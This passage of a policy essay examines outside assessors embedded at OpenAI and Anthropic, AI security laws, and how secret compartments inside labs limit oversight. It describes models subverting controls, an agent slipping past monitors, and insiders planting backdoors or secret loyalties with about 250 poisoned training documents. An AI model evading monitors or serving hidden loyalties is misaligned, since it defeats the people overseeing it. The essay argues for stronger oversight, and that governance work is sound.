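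OpenAI gives each assessor the material it considers necessary to investigate an agreed question. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from the organization will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

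| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
| What the company may redact | Agreed categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November study | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
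| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees have said | Its own report, but no results about internal-only models |
| Delay | METR's study came out within a week of the month it covered | OpenAI may ask for one | OpenAI may ask for one |

The restriction on internal-only models weakens Transluce's public report most. A company's newest models are usually internal, and Transluce can study at least one such model but can't publish what it finds. OpenAI must, however, let the full report go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publicly report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends.

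Under the terms of its agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may not publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that an employee who knows about a danger and has no documents can't be sure the public will hear of it.

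METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well help to make the models safer, but OpenAI would have had less reason to treat a company it might buy as an independent check.

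METR now works inside two competing companies. The Brewer–Nash rule would require it to use a separate team for each. OpenAI's protocols for assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off" periods, which could keep people who have seen one lab's secrets from moving straight to work on the other's.

These assessments cover the behaviour of models, the quality of safety tests and the pace of research. None is designed to test whether one team can get at another's secrets. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitors, which comes closest because an AI agent that slips past a monitor might also carry information between projects. An assessor working inside a company may notice that the wrong people can open a project's files, but she isn't there to check for that. The announced projects also don't cover the companies' promises about customers'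 unpublished work.

### What the law requires

In laws on the most capable AI systems, security mainly means protecting model weights. Four sets of rules apply or will soon apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Rules | Security duties | Outside check | Separation inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | A signatory names the attackers it defends against, including insiders, and protects the weights of unreleased models | The European Commission's AI Office | Only around the weights, through limits on access and vetting of staff |
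| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company | The state can sue, but there is no routine audit | Only around the weights |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The state can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | No general duty to wall off projects |
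| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Much like California's | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Probably only if the developer's own framework includes it |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer can sign it to show that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which include adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Neither the code nor the state laws require a company to protect a training recipe from its own staff. Legislators had little reason to require this, because a stolen recipe mainly hurts the company that owned it, whereas stolen weights could let someone run a dangerous model without its safeguards.

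Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could become the first regular outside check on a lab's compartments, depending on what the auditors examine and what standard they use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document designed to meet the basic requirements of several AI laws, including California's and the EU's. If an auditor checks a company only against a document like this, the company can avoid scrutiny of its compartments by not mentioning them, while a company that describes them in detail gives the auditor more to find fault with. Illinois could remove this incentive to leave compartments out by setting a minimum list of checks, such as the ones in the Heron example.

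### Who can object to a hidden project

When a company limits who can see a project to prevent leaks, it also reduces the number of people who could object to it. Suppose each person who can see a project has a 2% chance of noticing something dangerous in it and speaking up. If 1,000 people can see it, someone almost certainly will. With 30 people, the chance that someone will falls to 45% (1 − 0.98^30), and with five, to 10%.

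Computer-security experts have long distrusted secrecy for a related reason. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this distrust to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy knew how it worked. Designers who rely on hiding a system may miss weaknesses that "many eyes" can find. The principle doesn't apply directly to a training recipe, which, unlike a good cipher, loses its value when competitors learn it. But colleagues who can read the recipe may still find its mistakes. The paper also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it. Most of the 1,000 employees would never look at the project, so the 2% in the calculation is probably too high for a large group.

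Tampering is the most serious thing a wall could hide. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe how an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They also warn of secret loyalties, which would lead a model to serve someone's interests without any trigger. They thought that backdoors were already feasible but that the models of the time were not capable enough for a sophisticated secret loyalty. Their list of possible attackers includes insiders.

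An insider might need to add only a few documents to the training data to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If the training set has a billion documents, a reviewer who reads 100,000 of them at random has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one of the 250. Records of who added each document would help much more, especially if they were tamper-proof. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof records along with strict access controls. But someone outside the project's leadership has to be able to read the records, or an insider at the top could ignore what they show.

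A test of the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development, including one involving Hugging Face. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo would gain work if companies accepted this argument, but the point about timing is sound.

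Employees who object may risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three internal critics in 2026. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded from the firings that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, cited the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. The firings could discourage other employees from speaking up, whether OpenAI was punishing a leak or criticism.

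### Cleared reviewers, safe channels and open doors

The easiest remedy is to put safety staff on every compartment's access list. Suppose the 30-person project in the calculation above adds two reviewers whose job is to look for trouble, and each has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that someone notices and speaks up rises from 45% to 86%, while the yearly risk of a leak, by the earlier toy calculation, rises only from 3.0% to 3.2%.

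This works only if the reviewers are free to object, so the project's leader shouldn't choose them or decide their pay. The company also has to decide how many compartments each reviewer may enter. A lab with 20 compartments could use 40 reviewers with access to one compartment each, or two reviewers with access to all 20. The two would be better at spotting a problem that spans several projects, but a spy would try to recruit them first. Letting each reviewer cover three or four related projects would be a reasonable compromise.

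Staff also need someone outside the project to whom they can safely report concerns. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and a confidentiality agreement can't prevent this. A safety reviewer on Heron could therefore take a concern outside the compartment if she had reasonable cause to believe that the project broke the act or posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A Heron engineer without safety duties may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Federal trade-secret law gives both some protection. Since 2016, it has let people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

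SB 53 also requires large developers to offer their safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Compartments make anonymity harder to keep. If only five people know about a project, a complaint about it has at most five likely authors, and the details may point to one of them. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers interview every member of every secret project twice a year. Then nobody stands out for asking for a meeting, and a manager who learns of a complaint can't easily tell which interview it came from.

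Assessors who could enter any compartment would provide a stronger check, because the company doesn't employ them. The OpenAI agreements don't give anyone that right, and Anthropic's terms give assessors only about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have. An assessor would need a complete list of compartments, under codewords if necessary, and the right to inspect any of them without notice. If she inspected four of 20 at random each year, any given compartment would have about a 49% chance of being inspected at least once in three years (1 − 0.8^3). To limit what she could leak, the company could require her to read the files on its own machines and take away only her report.

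The company might leave a project off the list, so the assessor should compare the list with records of who has used the company's chips. Training a large model takes too much computing power to hide from someone who can see the totals. She would still miss a small project that used little or no computing power.
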